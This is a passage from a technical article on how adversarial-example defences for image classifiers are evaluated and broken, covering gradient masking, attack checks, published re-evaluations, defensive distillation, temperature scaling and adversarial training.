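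The gradient is also unchanged. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the second logit at a rate of 1, which becomes 100 after the multiplication. The table gives each loss and its slope with respect to this pixel in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Loss | Value, original logits | Value, logits × 100 | Slope, original logits | Slope, logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
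| Margin of the correct class | 4 | 400 | −1 | −100 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The margin still has a usable gradient, but the size of that gradient changes. This doesn't affect an attack that follows only the gradient's sign, but a penalty attack has to find a new value for its constant c.

DLR needs at least three classes, and it does not help when randomness or a non-differentiable step spoils the gradient. If the second- and third-largest logits are equal, the derivative of DLR with respect to the correct class's logit is zero, so the attack raises one wrong class's logit and lowers another's without directly lowering the correct class's.

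An evaluator can test any other loss by dividing the logits by a constant and running the attack again. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a defence whose largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. Since the division changed no labels, the six-point difference could only come from a weakness in the original attack.

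Rescaling did not fully fix the attack. This network assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed class vectors, so Tramèr and colleagues directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's vector. Accuracy then fell below 0.5% at an L∞ perturbation of 0.031.

### Unlimited perturbations

An attack with no limit on distance should always succeed, because it can turn an image into any other valid image, including one from another class. Minimum-norm attacks have no such limit, so an evaluator can check this without an extra run by counting the images for which the attack returned nothing.

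An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image uniformly grey. A deterministic classifier gives all the grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them. One defence, which combines several networks through error-correcting codes, had nearly 40% accuracy at this distance in its designers' tests. They took the steep fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen to 10% or less.

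Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a sigmoid function followed by a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. They removed the unstable operations, used the C&W hinge loss, targeted each wrong class from five starting points, and kept any successful adversarial example found during the search. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

### More steps, and one step against many

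A longer run should do at least as well as a shorter one, provided the attack returns its best image. Pintor and colleagues found that the projected gradient descent code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, even when an earlier one had succeeded. With that code, extra steps can lower the success rate.

If the attack's success rate is still rising at the end of a run, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. Pintor and colleagues measure the share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last ten steps, and flag the run if that share is 1% or more. For example, if an attack lowers its best loss from 5 to 1, and the last ten steps lower it from 1.2 to 1, the share is 0.2/4, or 5%.

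An ensemble defence that trains several networks to make different predictions shows how much this can matter. Its designers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if it moved the same way every time. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 in stages, with an L∞ budget of 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
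| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference, but switching to a different kind of attack did, so convergence shows only that one search has finished.

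Iterative attacks should also beat single-step ones, because they can correct their direction as the image changes. If a single-step attack does better, that suggests the iterative one is stuck. Withstanding a single-step attack is little evidence of robustness by itself. The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in each layer, used only single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at every step, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at a perturbation size of 0.031.

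### Transferred and gradient-free attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker without access to the weights can do. So if adversarial examples made on another network work better against the defended network than a direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak.

This check exposed a weakness in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, a network with this defence and adversarial training was 80% accurate under the white-box attack used by the defence's designers, but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from another network. A stronger white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30%.

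Passing a transfer-attack check is weaker evidence than failing one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't refute a claimed accuracy under attack of less than about 50%. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if their training started from different random weights.

Gradient-free attacks query the network instead of computing its gradient. If a defence rounds its logits to the nearest 0.001, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But if brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a logit from 2.000 to 2.030, the attacker can still estimate a slope of 3. Randomised defences can disrupt these attacks too, because a change in the output may come from the randomness rather than the pixel. An evaluator therefore has to average over repeated queries before drawing a conclusion.

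### What remained of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. To attack defences with a non-differentiable step, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence rounds a pixel from 0.62 to 0.6, the true derivative of the rounding is zero. BPDA treats it as 1, so the gradient from the rest of the network reaches the pixel. For randomised defences, they averaged gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

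| Defence | Dataset and distance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues describe six of the seven defences as completely circumvented, although PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy under attack and a method for detecting adversarial examples kept 5%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not overturn the claims made for them.

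Two years later, most designers were testing each defence with attacks adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with known techniques. The next table covers the defences with comparable CIFAR-10 results for L∞ distance. The "before" column gives the designers' claims or the result of a standard attack.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
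|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Fixed class vectors | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
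| Adversarially trained detectors, with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as the classifier | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The other results were similar. A defence against L0 attacks on MNIST was reported to have over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels, but the C&W L0 attack succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. A speech-recognition defence raised the median L∞ distance of adversarial examples only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 values.

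Much of the accuracy that remained under attack came from the underlying network. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, kept 43.9% accuracy, but its base network had 42.5% without the blending. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, may be a partial exception. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the network trained on these reconstructions below 10%, even with the reconstruction step removed. They claim only that the published tests had not supported the claims made for the thirteen defences, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

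Several defences made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while the same architecture kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, against 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This is probably because the defence also weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned from strong adversarial examples.

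Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences, some of which the earlier studies may also have covered, and six image classifiers from a widely used benchmark. They found that the benchmark models' robustness claims might be unreliable too. Besides checking for unusable gradients, discarded successes and unfinished searches, they look for attacks that fool a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself. This can happen when an evaluator leaves a JPEG compression step out of the copy because the step is hard to differentiate.

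### Attacks that pass the checks and still fail

Some bad evaluations show no obvious warning signs. One detector in the study by Tramèr and colleagues adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. Ordinary attacks produce images that are unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the detector detects both. Tramèr and colleagues instead made each image match the logits of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. The detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4% to zero.

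The original attack on the adversarially trained detectors in the last rows of the table wasted part of its perturbation. It tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, when only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image. The defence had also seemed sound, because its networks were simple and the attack was designed for the whole defence. Targeting one class and its detector at a time lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. Running the original attack for more steps would not have fixed the problem, because a higher loss did not always mean a more successful attack.

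Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against treating Athalye and colleagues' five signs as a conclusive test, a practice that had become common for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had noted that the signs may not cover every case. Failing a check is good evidence that an attack is flawed, but passing every check only rules out known faults.

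### Extended defensive distillation

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still repeats the original figures for defensive distillation, and its passage on the method doesn't mention the attacks that broke it.

Papernot and McDaniel proposed a successor in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). The second network learns from labels that combine the correct class with a measure of the first network's uncertainty, instead of from the first network's class probabilities. When that uncertainty is higher, more of the label's weight goes to an added outlier class. For example, the label for a clear 7 might keep nearly all its weight on class 7, while the label for an ambiguous 7 might put 0.8 on class 7 and 0.2 on the outlier class. The network can then assign a suspicious image to the outlier class instead of choosing a digit.

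Papernot and McDaniel accepted that the original method had limitations and called defence against adversarial examples largely an open problem. They claimed that their extension effectively addressed some of the recent attacks. The extension was not among the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested or the thirteen in the 2020 study, so those results neither support nor refute the claim.

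With an outlier class, a successful attack must raise a wrong digit's logit above those of both the correct class and the outlier class. Suppose the logits are 5 for the correct class, 3 for a wrong digit and 4 for the outlier class. Raising the outlier logit to 6 changes the label, so an ordinary untargeted attack would stop there, even though the defence has detected the attack. The simplest suitable attack targets each wrong digit in turn with the C&W hinge, which already compares the target with every other class. The evaluator should count outlier predictions separately, as detections on attacked images and as false alarms on unaltered ones.

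### Training at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report that an even simpler change makes a network robust. They train one network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, then use and attack it at temperature 1. Katzir and Elovici had already trained networks this way in 2019 and reproduced the effect of defensive distillation.

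Xuan and colleagues used two attacks, 20-step projected gradient descent and a version of C&W, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training temperature | No attack | Projected gradient descent | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

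The results strongly suggest gradient masking. At a temperature of 100, projected gradient descent changed the label of fewer than 1% of images, while C&W left only 37% correctly classified. A network that was robust at this perturbation budget would have resisted both attacks. The C&W search was also evidently weak, since it left 19% accuracy on the ordinary network where projected gradient descent left none, so the 37% is a doubtful measure of robustness.

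Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose by 90 points between temperatures of 10 and 30, but accuracy under C&W rose by less than 4 points. This fits the explanation for distilled networks. At 99% confidence during training, the margin is about 46 at a temperature of 10 and 138 at a temperature of 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero when the margin exceeds about 104, so it does at 30 but not at 10.

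Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at temperature 1 avoids weakening the gradients. This removes the division by T, but the logits remain enlarged, as in distilled networks. Xuan and colleagues instead attribute the attack's failure to the network placing images at similar distances from all the wrong classes, which leaves an untargeted attack with no clear direction. Even if they are right, that would still be a weakness of the attack.

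They also acknowledge that the networks do not resist targeted attacks, and they exclude DLR and FAB from their claim because both pick one wrong class to approach. This undermines the claim of untargeted robustness, because any image that reaches a chosen wrong class is also misclassified. A defence that fails against targeted attacks therefore cannot resist untargeted attacks in general within the same budget. A proper test would divide the logits by the training temperature, target each wrong class, and add transferred examples.

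### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training, usually using projected gradient descent with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly.

This method withstands the checks better because it does not depend on making the attack's gradients fail. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network still worked on some images but did not reduce accuracy below the claimed level. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the tests for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The adversarially trained detectors behaved similarly when attacked using a suitable loss, since doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage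 point.

The attack used in training still has to be strong, as the failed combinations with other defences show. Xuan and colleagues also tried a high temperature in adversarial training, applying it only to the loss on unaltered images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step projected gradient descent rose from 42.6% to 49.2%. This gain is more plausible than the 94% without adversarial training, but they measured it with the same single attack, so it still needs to be confirmed with a stronger one.

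RobustBench ranks current defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a single perturbation size, but Scionis and colleagues point out that best-practice guidelines have long recommended reporting the whole robustness curve. A defence's rank can change with the perturbation size, so it holds only for the distance measure and size tested.
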